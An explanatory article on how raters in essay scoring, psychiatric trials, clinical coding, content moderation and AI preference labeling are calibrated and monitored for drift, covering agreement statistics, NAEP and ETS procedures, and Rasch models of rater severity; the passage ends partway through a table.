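# Rater Calibration and Drift: Evidence from Essay Scoring, Clinical Rating, Medical Coding and Content Moderation for AI Preference Labeling

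## What calibration and drift mean

Testing companies, hospitals, clinical researchers and AI developers all rely on people who judge material against written criteria. Usually many raters share the work over weeks or months, and the organization pools their scores as if one person had given them all. Pooling is fair only if all raters interpret the criteria the same way and continue to do so. ETS (2010), the American testing organization that runs the GRE, stated that each of its raters must apply the rubric, the written criteria for each score, "in the same way every time."

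Eckes (2017), in *Rater effects*, describes raters as constructing a judgment from their professional experience, their expectations and their own reading of the scale, so some of the variation in scores comes from the raters rather than the work being scored. Calibration is the effort to bring raters to a shared reading of the rubric and to check that they have one. Drift is a change over time in how a rater, or a whole group of raters, applies the same criteria. Wendler, Glazer and Cline (2019), in *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test*, treat calibration as a control on drift. Raters score a set of essays that already have agreed scores to show that they can score accurately at every point of the scale. But some programs call the qualifying test that a rater must pass before starting work a "calibration test", and others use "calibration" to mean a meeting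 where raters score the same items and discuss their differences.

### Six kinds of judging

Essay scoring is the model for much of what follows. A rater reads an essay, compares it with the rubric and gives it a whole number on a short scale, often repeating this for hundreds of essays in a few days.

In trials of psychiatric treatments, an interviewer questions the patient and scores each symptom on a published scale. The trial's result may depend on those scores, so a rater who grows more lenient halfway through can make patients look healthier or sicker than they are. The protocol for *Multisite randomised controlled trial of trauma-focused cognitive behaviour therapy for psychosis* requires assessors to reach more than 80% agreement with the trial coordinators on training videos before they begin. It also requires repeat reliability checks every four to six months to limit drift.

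Observers who code behavior watch people, live or on video, and record each act under a category. In Taplin and Reid's *Effects of Instructional Set and Experimenter Influence On Observer Reliability* (1973), observers watched mothers and children on tape and used 19 categories for what a person did and seven more for how others reacted.

Hospitals employ another sort of coder. According to UK LLC's *Coded variables in NHS England datasets*, specialist staff in English hospitals read a patient's case notes after discharge and translate them into standard codes, using systems such as ICD-10, the international classification of diseases. Health authorities use the codes to decide what to pay the hospital, among other things. Blackpool Teaching Hospitals' *The Importance of Clinical Coding* calls this translation "clinical coding", but the same phrase can also mean coding how patients behave,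 for instance in a recorded therapy session. The evidence on drift covers both jobs, which are quite different. A diagnosis coder works from a written record with a rulebook at hand, while an observer of behavior has to notice each act as it goes by.

Content moderators apply an online platform's written policy to decide which users' posts stay up. In preference labeling for AI, a labeler typically reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Developers use those marks to train a reward model, which predicts which responses people will prefer, and then use its predictions to train the AI system. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists "annotator drift" among the common errors in preference data and suggests calibration tasks and periodic audits, which essay scoring already uses. It also notes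 that there may be no single correct preference, a problem that essay scoring mostly avoids. For example, one user may prefer a detailed answer that another finds too wordy.

### Severity, accuracy and agreement

Severity is a rater's tendency to score work lower than other raters do, or lower than the work's consensus score, which is a score several experts agreed on. Leniency is the opposite. The two comparisons can give different results. For example, a generous rater in an equally generous group is lenient compared with the consensus scores but not compared with colleagues.

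Accuracy is how closely a rater matches consensus scores. A rater with no severity can still be inaccurate. For example, a rater who scores five essays a point too high and five a point too low has an average error of zero but has scored every essay wrong. Accuracy also depends on whether the experts who set the consensus scores were right. ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021) describes one program in which staff re-examine a pre-scored response when fewer than 60% of raters give it the consensus score, and replace it if they decide the consensus was wrong. When a senior rater rescores some of a rater's work, ETS does not count the new scores as consensus scores, because they are one person's opinion.

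Agreement is how closely raters match each other, whether or not they are right. Eckes warns that raters can agree closely and still be inaccurate, and says that high agreement is usually taken as a sign of accuracy. ETS similarly says that agreement cannot confirm that raters are using the rubric as intended. Low agreement, however, may be a sign that the rubric is vague.

Both older and newer papers use "reliability" for several of these things. Taplin and Reid's "observer reliability" is accuracy, because it measures how well observers' codings match criterion codings that two of the experimenters prepared together. In *Reliability and Validity Assessment of the Observation of Human-Animal Interaction for Research*, "inter-rater reliability" is agreement between coders, and "intra-rater reliability" is how consistent a coder's observations are over time. Readers therefore need to know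 what a study compared before interpreting its numbers.

### Four changes that all go by the name of drift

A single rater may become harsher or more lenient. There is a small example in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical habit in research papers, for which two raters labeled items and could mark them "annoying." One rater marked 5.6% of recent items as annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, on a different day. Within each batch the rate stayed flat, so the rater's threshold seems to have moved between the two days. (The team had analyzed the first batch before the second began, so the analysis may have primed the rater.)

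The other rater in that study was inconsistent but did not drift in one direction. This rater changed the label on 19 of 80 items shown again as hidden repeats. But labels moved into "annoying" three times and out of it four times, and the overall rate held steady after the first fifth of the work. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports a related inconsistency in two sets of human preference scores, where the typical person treated similar prompts differently. On its own, this is not evidence of drift either, because drift requires a change over time.

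A rater may also become less accurate without leaning in either direction. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) looked for such cases in CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which 2,571 crowd workers classified 10,000 small images with an average accuracy of 94.9%. It found 18 workers, under 1% of the total, whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of a session. Workers labeled only about 200 images each on average, so some of these declines may be due to chance. One worker highlighted in the paper improved over the first images, stayed nearly perfect for most of the session, then declined and partly recovered. Such changes are easy to measure because the images have right answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that preference labels also shift with the labeler's state during the work, but a fall in quality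 would be much harder to detect in those labels.

Raters' standards may also diverge. Suppose ten raters begin a month with nearly identical standards, and by the end five of them score half a point higher than before and five score half a point lower. The average score has not changed, but an essay's score now depends on who reads it.

Finally, scoring by the whole group may become stricter or more lenient. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) addresses this case for testing programs that use the same question on two occasions. It gives differences in training as a possible cause, so the group's scoring can shift without any rater changing their own standard, if new raters learned a slightly different reading of the rubric. The shift distorts comparisons over time, since a more lenient group makes this year's students look better than last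 year's. Programs test for it by trend rescoring, in which they mix old responses into current work and compare the new scores with the original ones. Donoghue and Sgammato note that in the worst cases a program has to drop the question.

Definitions of drift differ on whether this group movement counts. *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)* (2001) applies the term to interactions between rater and time, in which raters change differently from their colleagues. Raters who all change identically show no drift by this definition. ETS defines drift as change in the implicit standards that raters use, and looks for it in the group as a whole. *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time* (2009) counts changes in a rater's accuracy and changes in how a rater uses the categories of the scale, such as giving middling scores more often.

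### Two raters who drift together

In a hypothetical example, two raters score the same ten essays on a scale from 1 to 6. The essays' consensus scores are 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 and 5, and in January both raters give exactly those scores. In March they score ten new essays with the same consensus scores, but both have become one point too generous and give 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6 and 6.

The two raters agreed with each other 100% of the time in both January and March, but their exact accuracy fell from 100% to zero. A program that checks its raters only by comparing them with each other would find nothing wrong, and might treat these two as a model for the rest. Comparing either rater's scores with the consensus scores would reveal the problem.

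### How to read the agreement statistics

Researchers use the same few statistics to compare raters with each other and with a standard. The simplest is percent agreement. Taplin and Reid divided the number of identical entries by the total of identical entries and errors, then multiplied by 100. The weakness of percent agreement is that two people who guess will sometimes give the same answer, and will do so most of the time if one answer is very common.

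Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing* gives the standard formula:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance and negative for agreement worse than chance. Suppose two moderators review the same 100 posts and each removes 10. They remove 5 of the same posts and both keep 85, so their observed agreement is 0.90. If each had removed a random 10%, both would remove a given post with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and both would keep it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Chance agreement is therefore 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. The 90% agreement hides how often they disagreed about removals, since they agreed on only 5 of the 15 posts that at least one of them removed. Two labelers who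 each prefer the left-hand response half the time, and who also agree on 90 cases in 100, would have a kappa of 0.80 because their chance agreement is only 0.50.

Plain kappa weights all disagreements equally, which makes little sense on an ordered scale, where 3 versus 4 is a smaller disagreement than 1 versus 6. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) also corrects for chance, but it weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap, and a three-point gap nine times as much.

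The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of variation in scores that comes from the things rated, as opposed to raters or error. If real differences between patients contribute 9 units of variance and everything else contributes 3, the ICC is 9/12, or 0.75. If the same raters then score more similar patients, whose real differences contribute only 3 units, and everything else still contributes 3, the ICC drops to 0.50 even though nobody is rating any worse. The ICC has two main forms. The "absolute agreement" form counts a constant gap between raters as error, and the "consistency" form ignores it.

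These numbers are not interchangeable. *The layer of lesson preparation delegated to AI predicts classroom discourse quality*, a study of videotaped mathematics lessons, reports a kappa of 0.72 for how its coders classified the level of individual questions and an ICC of 0.887 for the same coders' counts of higher-order questions per lesson. Their disagreements about single turns of conversation partly cancelled out over a whole lesson.

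Applied to the two generous raters in March, the statistics come out as follows.

| Statistic | The two raters compared with each other | Either rater compared with the consensus scores |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 100% | 0% |
| Kappa | 1.00 | −0.27 |
| QWK | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| ICC, consistency | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The raters agree perfectly with one another. Even against the consensus scores, QWK is 0.68, which looks respectable although every score is wrong, because each error is only one point and the essays are still in the correct order. The consistency form of the ICC is unaffected by the change. Measuring severity requires a simpler statistic, such as the average difference from the consensus score, or a statistical model that estimates severity for each rater.

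ETS describes programs that calculate QWK twice, once between raters and once against pre-scored responses. One program investigated whenever QWK fell below 0.75 between raters or below 0.80 against pre-scored responses. The two raters in the example would pass the check on agreement but fail the one on accuracy. Teams that collect preference labels often have no consensus scores to compare with, so they can fill in only the middle column of the table.

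Rothman, Yavorsky and colleagues (2011) found a similar gap among real raters in *Quantifying rater drift on the HAM-D*. They tested 167 people who had trained on the Hamilton Depression Scale, a standard measure of depression in clinical trials. Straight after training, the group's ICC was 0.752 and its match with expert ratings was 99.3%. Twelve months later, the ICC was 0.730, but the match with expert ratings had fallen to 87%. The raters scored only two videotaped interviews, very few to base an ICC on, so its small change is weak evidence that agreement held up. The fall in the match with expert ratings is clearer evidence of drift, which the ICC alone would barely have shown.

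## How scoring programs calibrate and monitor raters

Two raters can drift together without disagreeing, so large testing programs do not rely on agreement alone. Raters in these programs study responses that experts have already scored, practice, take a qualifying test and then score live responses while supervisors check samples of their work. One such program is the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of American school students. NCES, the US government's education statistics agency, runs NAEP and lists 246 raters and 25 supervisors for the spring 2019 reading assessment, working in two cities for about six weeks. In 2022, 128 raters scored reading responses from home.

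### Choosing anchor examples

A rubric leaves room for interpretation. On an illustrative five-point writing scale from ETS, a 4 is "generally well-developed" and a 3 is "obviously flawed" but competent, and many real essays fit both descriptions. Anchor examples help raters score such essays by showing real responses with an agreed score and the reason for it.

ETS wants each program to record which experts agreed on the consensus scores and what their qualifications were. The example responses should cover every point of the scale and different ways of earning the same score. If every top-scoring example were long and formal, raters might learn to reward length and formality. Raters also need examples of off-topic and unscorable responses, and a rule for when to pass a response to someone more senior.

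For NAEP, scoring staff print 200 sample responses to each item. A committee of educators, subject experts and curriculum specialists reviews samples from this pool, which supplies the anchor examples, practice sets and qualifying tests. The committee's review also refines the rubric before any rater sees it. This matters because raters trained on a vague rubric mostly learn the trainer's own interpretation of it. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* likewise puts the writing of items and rubrics first among three opportunities to reduce rater error, ahead of any work with the raters themselves.

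### Training and the qualifying test

Most rater training resembles frame-of-reference training, a method from research on job performance ratings that gives raters a shared standard. An older approach, rater error training, warned raters against typical mistakes such as leniency, with inconsistent results. In frame-of-reference training, the trainer describes behavior that would earn a high or a low score on each dimension of the scale. Everyone then rates the same practice performance and discusses the scores, and the trainer reveals and explains the target score. In experiments, this training may take only 45 minutes.

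Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, pooled more than four times as many studies as an earlier meta-analysis and found that frame-of-reference training improves accuracy, but some kinds more than others. One of the kinds that improved most was Borman's differential accuracy, which is based on the correlation between a rater's scores and the target scores on each dimension. A rater who scored everyone exactly one point too high would still get a perfect result on that measure, so it cannot detect a uniform shift in severity.

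NAEP trains raters in teams of 10 to 12, each with a trainer and a supervisor. According to NCES, a team learns one test item and scores every response to it before moving to the next, so that raters have only one set of rules in mind at a time.

For longer items and some short ones, each rater must then qualify individually. NCES's *Qualifying Sets*, last updated in 2008, describes two sets of 10 to 12 responses that cover the range of scores and, in some subjects, include both strong and weak examples of the same score. Raters must match the assigned scores exactly on 90% of responses for two-point items, 80% for three-point items and 70% for items with four to six points. If a rater falls short, the trainer can allow probationary scoring under set conditions, provide more training or ask for the rater's removal. ETS notes that programs commonly allow a second attempt.

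Tests this short misclassify some raters. Suppose a test has 10 responses and a pass mark of 70%. A rater who matches the consensus score on only 60% of all responses would still pass about 38% of the time, and one who matches it on 80% would fail about 12% of the time. With 20 responses, those figures fall to about 25% and 9%.

ETS asks programs to estimate how often their qualifying tests lead to the right decision, and to check whether test results predict how accurately raters score afterward. The second check is hard because a program normally has no later scores from people who failed. ETS suggests that programs could run a special study in which raters who failed the test still score under normal conditions.

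### A calibration meeting, step by step

Raters also meet to compare their scores, during training and after live scoring begins. The details vary by organization, but together the procedures form five steps: scoring independently, sharing the scores, discussing them against the rubric, recording a ruling and testing on a new set.

Suppose people meet to discuss how to score a history question that asks how American colonists resisted British taxes. They use an ETS rubric that gives two points for two accurate pieces of evidence and one point for one. A student writes that the colonists boycotted tea and threw tea into Boston harbor. The people at the meeting have to decide whether that is two pieces of evidence or one piece about tea.

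Each rater first scores the response alone. In the NAEP procedure that NCES's *Calibration* describes, all team members score the same 10 to 20 responses before the trainer reviews the results. A score given after hearing a colleague's opinion is poor evidence of how the rater reads the rubric. *Marker effects and examination reliability* (Baird, Hayes and colleagues, 2013), a study of British school examinations, cites earlier research in which seeing the first mark biased the second.

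The raters then reveal their scores together. Suppose three gave the tea answer a 2 and two gave it a 1. Great Schools Partnership's *Exemplar Identification Protocol* (2015), a draft procedure for teachers, has the group chart all the scores and separate the agreed responses from disputed ones like this one. The group discusses the agreed responses first, pointing to specific passages in the student's work. This is useful because two raters can give the same score for different reasons and then disagree about the next response.

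Participants explain their scores on the disputed responses by citing particular parts of the rubric. To settle the tea answer, the group has to establish what counts as a piece of evidence under the rubric, since a three-to-two vote isn't enough. If the rubric doesn't define the term, the group needs a ruling from whoever has authority over the rubric. Suppose the ruling is that two separate actions count as two pieces of evidence, even when both concern the same tax.

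Someone then records the ruling. The Virginia Department of Education's *Calibration Protocol*, which allows 60 to 70 minutes for a group of four to eight people, assigns one participant as recorder. NAEP trainers write scoring decisions on flip charts and wall charts, and supervisors make sure that raters take notes. NCES reports that refinements to the scoring materials are common in pilot and field-test scoring but much rarer in operational scoring. Late changes are a problem because a new rule partway through scoring leaves earlier responses scored under the old one.

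Finally, the raters score new responses without discussion. Scoring the tea answer again would test only their memory, since they all now know it earns a 2. A better test is an unseen answer that raises the same problem, perhaps one about boycotts of tea and of cloth. In the British examinations that Baird and colleagues studied, examiners had to complete practice sets within 48 hours of their standardization meeting, and team leaders checked the results before releasing live work.

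Only controlled experiments can establish whether such meetings improve later scoring, and a group that meets may settle on its own standard instead of the program's. Baird and colleagues describe an earlier analysis in which examiners' severity depended on which group they had trained with, even though the correct marks for the check scripts had been set centrally. They found little or no team effect in their own data, where nearly all the training took place online and examiners did not meet.

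### Checks during live scoring

A qualifying test measures a rater's performance only on the day of the test. ETS describes two ways for senior staff to monitor individual raters during live scoring. One is to mix validity responses, which already have consensus scores, unmarked into the rater's ordinary work. The other is back-rating, in which a scoring leader rescores some of the responses the rater has just scored. Programs that cannot insert validity responses rely heavily on back-rating.

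NAEP calls its version "backreading," and NCES's *Backreading* sets a target of at least 5% of all work each day. NCES also has a second rater score 5% of responses in assessments with large samples and 25% in those with smaller ones. Lead staff review the agreement reports daily.

ETS's best practices illustrate how these procedures work together with two case studies, a writing test for professional-school applicants and a social studies test for schoolchildren. ETS states that the scenarios and statistics are fictitious, so the QWK thresholds of 0.75 and 0.80 and the 60% rule for reviewing pre-scored responses do not describe a real program's practice.

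| | Writing test | Social studies test |
|---|---|---|
| Test takers | About 10,000 a month | About 75,000, once a year |
| Human scoring | Five days a week, all year | Three weeks a year, after a field test |
| Validity responses | About every 20th response | Every 10th response |
| Raters per scoring leader | 12 | 6 |
| Responses with two human scores | Random 5% | All |
| Group accuracy on validity responses (QWK) | Monthly; historical range 0.78–0.85 | Daily; flag at 0.80 |
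| Agreement between raters (QWK) | Monthly; historical range 0.73–0.83 | Daily; flag at 0.75 |
| Trend rescoring | 2,000 old responses a year | None |
| Review of pre-scored responses | Quarterly; flag below 60% exact agreement | Daily; flag below 70% or 80%, depending on the scale |

The social studies program monitors its raters more closely because they score for only a few weeks a year. The writing program has a stable group of experienced raters and temporarily monitors them more often when many new raters join or the test-taker population changes.

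The writing program compares each month's results with those from the previous two years and investigates anything outside that range. A month with a QWK of 0.74 between raters would therefore pass in the writing program but be flagged in the social studies program. Another weakness of using past results as the standard is that if scoring deteriorates slowly, the range moves down with it. ETS partly addresses this by having the writing program also investigate any trend that continues in one direction for several months.

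Even when one response in 20 is a validity response, one day's results are weak evidence about an individual rater. A rater who scores 100 essays would see about five validity responses, so a single error would change that day's accuracy by 20 percentage points. Programs need weeks of results to judge an individual fairly, which is one reason ETS recommends accumulating them. Validity responses are also probably easier to score than ordinary responses, because ETS wants each to have a clear consensus score and the writing program retires some that turn out to be borderline. A rater could score them accurately and still struggle with the borderline essays that are part of every day's work.

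Back-rating covers those essays, and it lets the leader explain what went wrong. But it compares raters' scores with one person's opinion. If a leader has become lenient, raters who follow the leader's corrections will become lenient too, and the back-rating results will improve. Validity responses would reveal this if their consensus scores were set before the leader became lenient.

When a second rater independently scores ordinary responses, neither score is known to be correct, but the check covers whatever test takers write. It can reveal an unclear rubric that a small set of well-chosen validity responses would not. It cannot detect a shift that all the raters share.

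Trend rescoring can show whether raters have become more lenient or severe than in earlier years. In the writing program, staff take 2,000 responses from the previous three years, with at least 25 at every score point, and mix them unmarked into current work. They group these responses by original score, compare each group's new average with that score, and flag a difference of 0.25 points. For example, if responses that originally earned a 2 now average 2.3, today's raters are probably more lenient at that point of the scale.

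This rule can raise false alarms at the ends of the scale. A response that originally earned the maximum of 5 can only stay the same or go down, so ordinary disagreement lowers the average even if standards have not changed. If 30% of those responses are rescored as 4s and the rest stay at 5, the average falls to 4.7 and the rule flags drift. Likewise, ordinary disagreement raises the average for responses that originally earned a 1. Statistical models can separate ordinary disagreement from real drift, but a program using the simple rule should at least check the middle of the scale before retraining anyone.

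For NAEP, NCES compares the agreement between old and new scores with the agreement that raters had with one another in the previous assessment. It expects the first to come within 8 percent of the second for items with two or three points, and within 10 percent for items with four to six. Unlike the 0.25-point rule, this allows for ordinary disagreement between raters. But an agreement percentage alone cannot show whether today's raters have become harsher or more lenient.

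Trend rescoring is slow when a program does it once a year, and it works only if the program reuses questions. For questions that are not reused, ETS suggests comparing scores with other data, such as multiple-choice results. If essay scores rise while multiple-choice results stay flat, raters may have become more lenient, or students may have become better writers.

### Why anchor examples go out of date

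Validity responses and trend rescoring both depend on old judgments, which ETS says can become unsuitable for several reasons. Test takers may start answering in ways that no anchor example illustrates. A program may revise its definition of the skill it wants to measure. A response that seemed clear to the experts may also turn out to be tricky once many raters have scored it.

The writing program's quarterly review flags pre-scored responses with low agreement. The raters may have drifted, or the consensus score may have been wrong from the start, so poor statistics alone are not enough reason to remove a response. If a program changed its consensus scores whenever most raters disagreed with them, it would erase the evidence of drift.

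Replacing anchor examples also carries a risk, since a new set may teach raters a slightly different standard. Keeping the old set protects comparisons with earlier years but prepares raters less well for what students write now. NAEP trainers can choose calibration sets either from older responses kept for trend scoring or from the current year's work.

### Clinical trials and British examinations

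Drug trials follow a similar sequence, but the rater has to gather the evidence as well as score it. The Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale (PANSS), the standard scale for schizophrenia trials, has 30 items scored from 1 (absent) to 7 (extreme), with a written description for every level. Opler, Yavorsky and Daniel (2017), who all worked for rater-training companies, set out the rules for using it. In doubtful cases, the rater gives the highest score whose criteria the patient fully meets, so a patient who lacks one required feature of a 4 cannot receive a 4.

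Traditionally, raters learned the scale at a meeting before each trial. They attended a lecture, scored videotaped interviews electronically and discussed the outlying scores. Trainers certified those who matched the expert "gold standard" on an agreed percentage of items. At a second meeting midway through the trial, the raters scored another video, and those whose scores fell outside the accepted range received further training.

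Opler and colleagues see a serious gap in this procedure because scoring a video does not test whether a rater can get the necessary information from a psychotic patient. Some programs now have raters interview trained actors. In *A new approach to rater training and certification in a multicenter clinical trial*, Kobak, Lipsitz and colleagues examined a program for 46 raters that covered interviewing skill as well as knowledge of the scale. Videos remain more common because actors cost more, especially when they are needed in several languages.

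In clinical trials, experts can review recordings of real interviews, much as a scoring leader back-rates essays, because it is hard to include a pre-scored patient among a clinician's appointments. Software can also flag unlikely combinations of scores. If a rater gives a patient 7 for grandiosity, which implies pervasive grandiose delusions, but 1 for delusions, one of the scores is probably wrong. An expert still has to decide whether the rater made a mistake or the patient is unusual. Because the software checks whether a patient's scores are consistent with each other, it would miss a rater who had become one point more lenient on every item.

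When West, Daniel and colleagues (2014) drew up recommendations for an industry committee, clinical research had no accepted standard for training raters. They suggested retraining particularly for long studies in which raters seldom use the scale. They also asked what happens to the data a rater has already collected if that rater fails recertification halfway through a trial, and advised sponsors to choose their policy before the trial begins. This question is easier for essay programs because they can rescore an essay, while nobody can repeat an interview with a patient as he was at the time.

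British examinations give more authority to one person than ETS, which requires a consensus of several experts. Baird and colleagues describe the system for geography and psychology papers from 2009 to 2011, in which a principal examiner set the standard for each paper. Senior examiners met to discuss the mark scheme (the rubric) and confirm the marks that the principal examiner had given to sample responses. All examiners then attended a standardization meeting or worked through the samples online. They could raise problems, but the principal examiner's judgment was final. This settles disputes quickly, but any peculiarity in the principal examiner's reading becomes the standard for everyone.

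During live marking, software gave examiners "seeded" responses that the principal examiner had already marked, the British equivalent of validity responses. The 2011 totals work out to roughly one seeded response in 28 for the average examiner in both geography and psychology. Supervisors also re-marked about 10% of geography responses and 6% of psychology responses that year. They could see the original mark, and their mark replaced it if they disagreed. This corrected the candidate's result but was a weaker test of the examiner than a blind second mark. An examiner whose marking was poor enough could lose the job, and a senior colleague would re-mark that person's work.

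### How often programs recalibrate

The prescribed intervals vary widely. NAEP trainers give a calibration set after any sustained break in scoring, even lunch. ETS mentions a qualifying test before every scoring session as one option, with the frequency depending on the test's stakes, the scoring method and the raters' experience. The British examiners standardized once for each examination. Opler and colleagues give every three to six months as an example schedule for retraining all the raters in a trial, but prefer to retrain individuals when their data suggest a problem. These intervals seem to be based more on the natural breaks in each kind of work than on any measured rate of drift.

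Procedural documents show what programs prescribe, but practice may differ. Evaluators for the Florida Department of Education's *Report on the Scoring of the FCAT Writing Assessment* visited each of three scoring sites twice, for three days each time, first to watch the initial training and then to monitor live scoring. Evaluators can use such visits to check whether raters follow the procedure, but not whether a different interval would have worked better.

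ETS treats how often to give qualifying tests as an open question and asks programs to collect evidence, when possible, for the frequency they choose. It also asks for experiments on different monitoring plans, especially before a program cuts back its checks. Opler and colleagues report that well-controlled comparisons of training methods are rare in clinical trials because sponsors are reluctant to vary the method within a trial. Comparisons between trials are a poor substitute because trials also differ in many other ways.

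## Statistical models of severity and drift

Validity responses make up only a small share of a rater's work. Statistical models can also use the ordinary responses, which have no consensus score, but they have to separate a rater's severity from the quality of the work the rater received. A rater whose scores average 3.0 when colleagues average 3.5 may be severe or may have received weaker essays.

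### Separating the rater from the essay

In the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), Eckes uses a writing test for learners of German to show how misleading raw averages can be. Eighteen trained raters scored essays by 307 examinees on three criteria, with levels coded from 2 to 5. Rater 10 and Rater 14 had almost identical averages, 3.48 and 3.45, but Rater 14 had received stronger essays. Eckes estimates that on work of average quality, Rater 10 would have averaged 3.94 and Rater 14 only 3.15.

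Such an estimate is possible because raters overlap. When two raters score the same essay, its quality cannot explain the difference between their scores. With enough overlap, a model can estimate each rater's severity and each examinee's ability together. The most widely used model for this is the many-facet Rasch model, in which a "facet" is anything that systematically affects a score, such as the examinee, the task or the rater:

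ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − β − α − τₖ

- Pₖ is the probability that this rater gives this examinee a score of k on this task, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the next score down.
- ln is the natural logarithm.
- θ (theta) is the examinee's ability.
- β (beta) is the difficulty of the task or criterion.
- α (alpha) is the rater's severity.
- τₖ (tau) is the step threshold, the added difficulty of getting a k instead of a k − 1. It allows the step from 4 to 5 to be harder than the step from 2 to 3.

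The ratio on the left is the odds of the higher of two neighboring scores, and its logarithm is measured in logits. Zero logits means even odds. One logit means odds of about 2.7 to 1, or a 73% chance of the higher score, and minus one logit means a 27% chance. Ability, difficulty and severity are also in logits, so the model can add and subtract them.

Suppose an examinee has an ability of 1.0, the task a difficulty of 0.2, the rater a severity of 0.3 and the step from 3 to 4 a threshold of 0.5. The right-hand side is 1.0 − 0.2 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0, so an essay that gets a 3 or a 4 is equally likely to get either. If the rater's severity rises by 0.5, the right-hand side falls to −0.5 logits. The odds of a 4 rather than a 3 fall to e^−0.5, or about 0.61 to 1, and the chance of a 4 falls from 50% to 0.61/1.61, or about 38%. The same rise matters less when one score is much more likely than the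 other. For example, it lowers a 95% chance of the higher score only to 92%.

In the German test, the raters' severities spanned 4.64 logits despite extensive training. An essay's odds of receiving the higher of two neighboring levels were therefore about 100 times greater with the most lenient rater than with the most severe one. Those two raters' average scores differed by 1.23 levels. At that rate, a 0.5-logit shift in severity changes a rater's average by only about 0.13 of a level, which is easy to overlook in a monthly report even though it changes the result for many borderline essays.

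The model also explains some of the agreement between raters. Raters 13 and 16 gave the same level to 12 of the 20 essays they shared, the second-highest agreement among 14 pairs. They were also the two most severe raters in the group, so they agreed partly because they were similarly severe.

### What a single severity number leaves out

The basic model assumes that a rater is equally severe with every essay, so a rater who is harsh with weak essays and generous with strong ones could appear average overall. Analysts look for such problems with fit statistics, which compare a rater's actual scores with the scores the model predicts. A value of 1 means the scores vary as much as expected, and higher values mean the rater is less predictable. One common rule accepts values from 0.5 to 1.5, and all eighteen raters in the German test fell within that range.

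*The Hierarchical Rater Model for Rated Test Items* (Patz, Junker and colleagues, 2002) makes the more serious criticism that the many-facet model treats several ratings of one response as independent evidence about the examinee. If 100 raters read one essay, the model's estimate of the writer's ability becomes extremely precise. But the ratings provide much less information about how the person would write on another topic than about that essay.

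Patz and colleagues propose an alternative that adds a step between the examinee and the rater. Each response has an unobserved "ideal rating", the score that an unbiased and perfectly consistent rater would give it. For each rater, a table gives the probability of scoring a response 1, 2, 3 and so on, given its ideal rating. Adding raters cannot make the model's estimates of ability more precise than they would be if the ideal ratings were known. This limit matters for drift because standard errors that are too small can make random variation look like real change.

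### Why raters must share items

If one team scores all the essays from northern schools and another scores all those from southern schools, lower northern scores may reflect more severe raters or weaker student writing. Analysts call such data disconnected because the two teams have no essay in common. Scoring more essays in the same way would not show which explanation is right.

The links can be indirect. If Rater A shares essays with Rater B, and B shares others with C, the model can compare A with C. In the German test, two raters scored each essay, but these pairings alone would have left 17 raters in three unconnected groups. Rater 06, who was not one of the 17, therefore scored two of the essays scored by each of them. Those 34 extra readings put everyone on the same scale. Validity responses can also provide links if raters see the same ones. *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT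 in the AP® English Literature and Composition* (Wolfe, Myford and colleagues, 2007) examined whether connecting raters through benchmark essays would make drift easier to detect.

A connected design makes comparison possible, but the comparison may still be poor. If only two essays link a rater to everyone else, one careless score on either distorts the estimate of that rater's severity. A program may also link this year's test to last year's through raters who worked on both, but this works well only if those raters have kept the same standard. Uto (2021), in *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model*, tests this design by simulating changes in some of the shared raters.

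### Adding time to the model

The basic model gives each rater one severity for the whole period, so it averages out any drift. The simplest extension adds a term, shared by all raters, for each day or month. It can describe a change in the group's average severity but not which raters changed. Another version estimates a separate severity for each rater in each period. *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)* used simulated data to test Rasch procedures for detecting raters who change in particular ways, such as scoring differently near the start or end of the work.

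Estimating a rater's severity separately for each period takes a lot of data. In the German test, the standard error of a severity estimate was 0.30 logits for a rater with 20 essays and 0.15 for one with 68. With 20 essays in each of two months, the standard error of the change between them would be about 0.42 logits, so a real shift of 0.5 would be hard to distinguish from chance. With 68 essays a month, it would be about 0.21, and the same shift would be detectable.

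Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, makes better use of limited data by linking each period to the one before. For rater r in period t, the model assumes:

severity in period t ~ Normal(severity in period t − 1, σᵣ)

A rater's severity today is probably close to yesterday's, and σᵣ (sigma) describes how far it typically moves. Each rater has their own σᵣ, which summarizes how much that rater drifts. The model is Bayesian, so it combines the data with a prior, which here describes how large the analyst expects σᵣ to be before seeing the data. The estimate of today's severity stays near yesterday's if the rater has scored only a few essays today, but depends mostly on today's scores if the rater has scored many.

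Uto tested the model on simulated scores from 5 or 10 raters over 3 or 5 periods. About 60% of the simulated raters were fairly stable and the rest drifted more strongly. The table gives the typical error in the severity estimates, averaged over all the settings. Uto's units are 1.7 times larger than ordinary logits, so the figures here are converted to logits.

| Raters per essay | Error with unlinked periods (logits) | Error with linked periods (logits) |
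|---|---|---|
| All | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Three | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Two | 0.68 | 0.47 |

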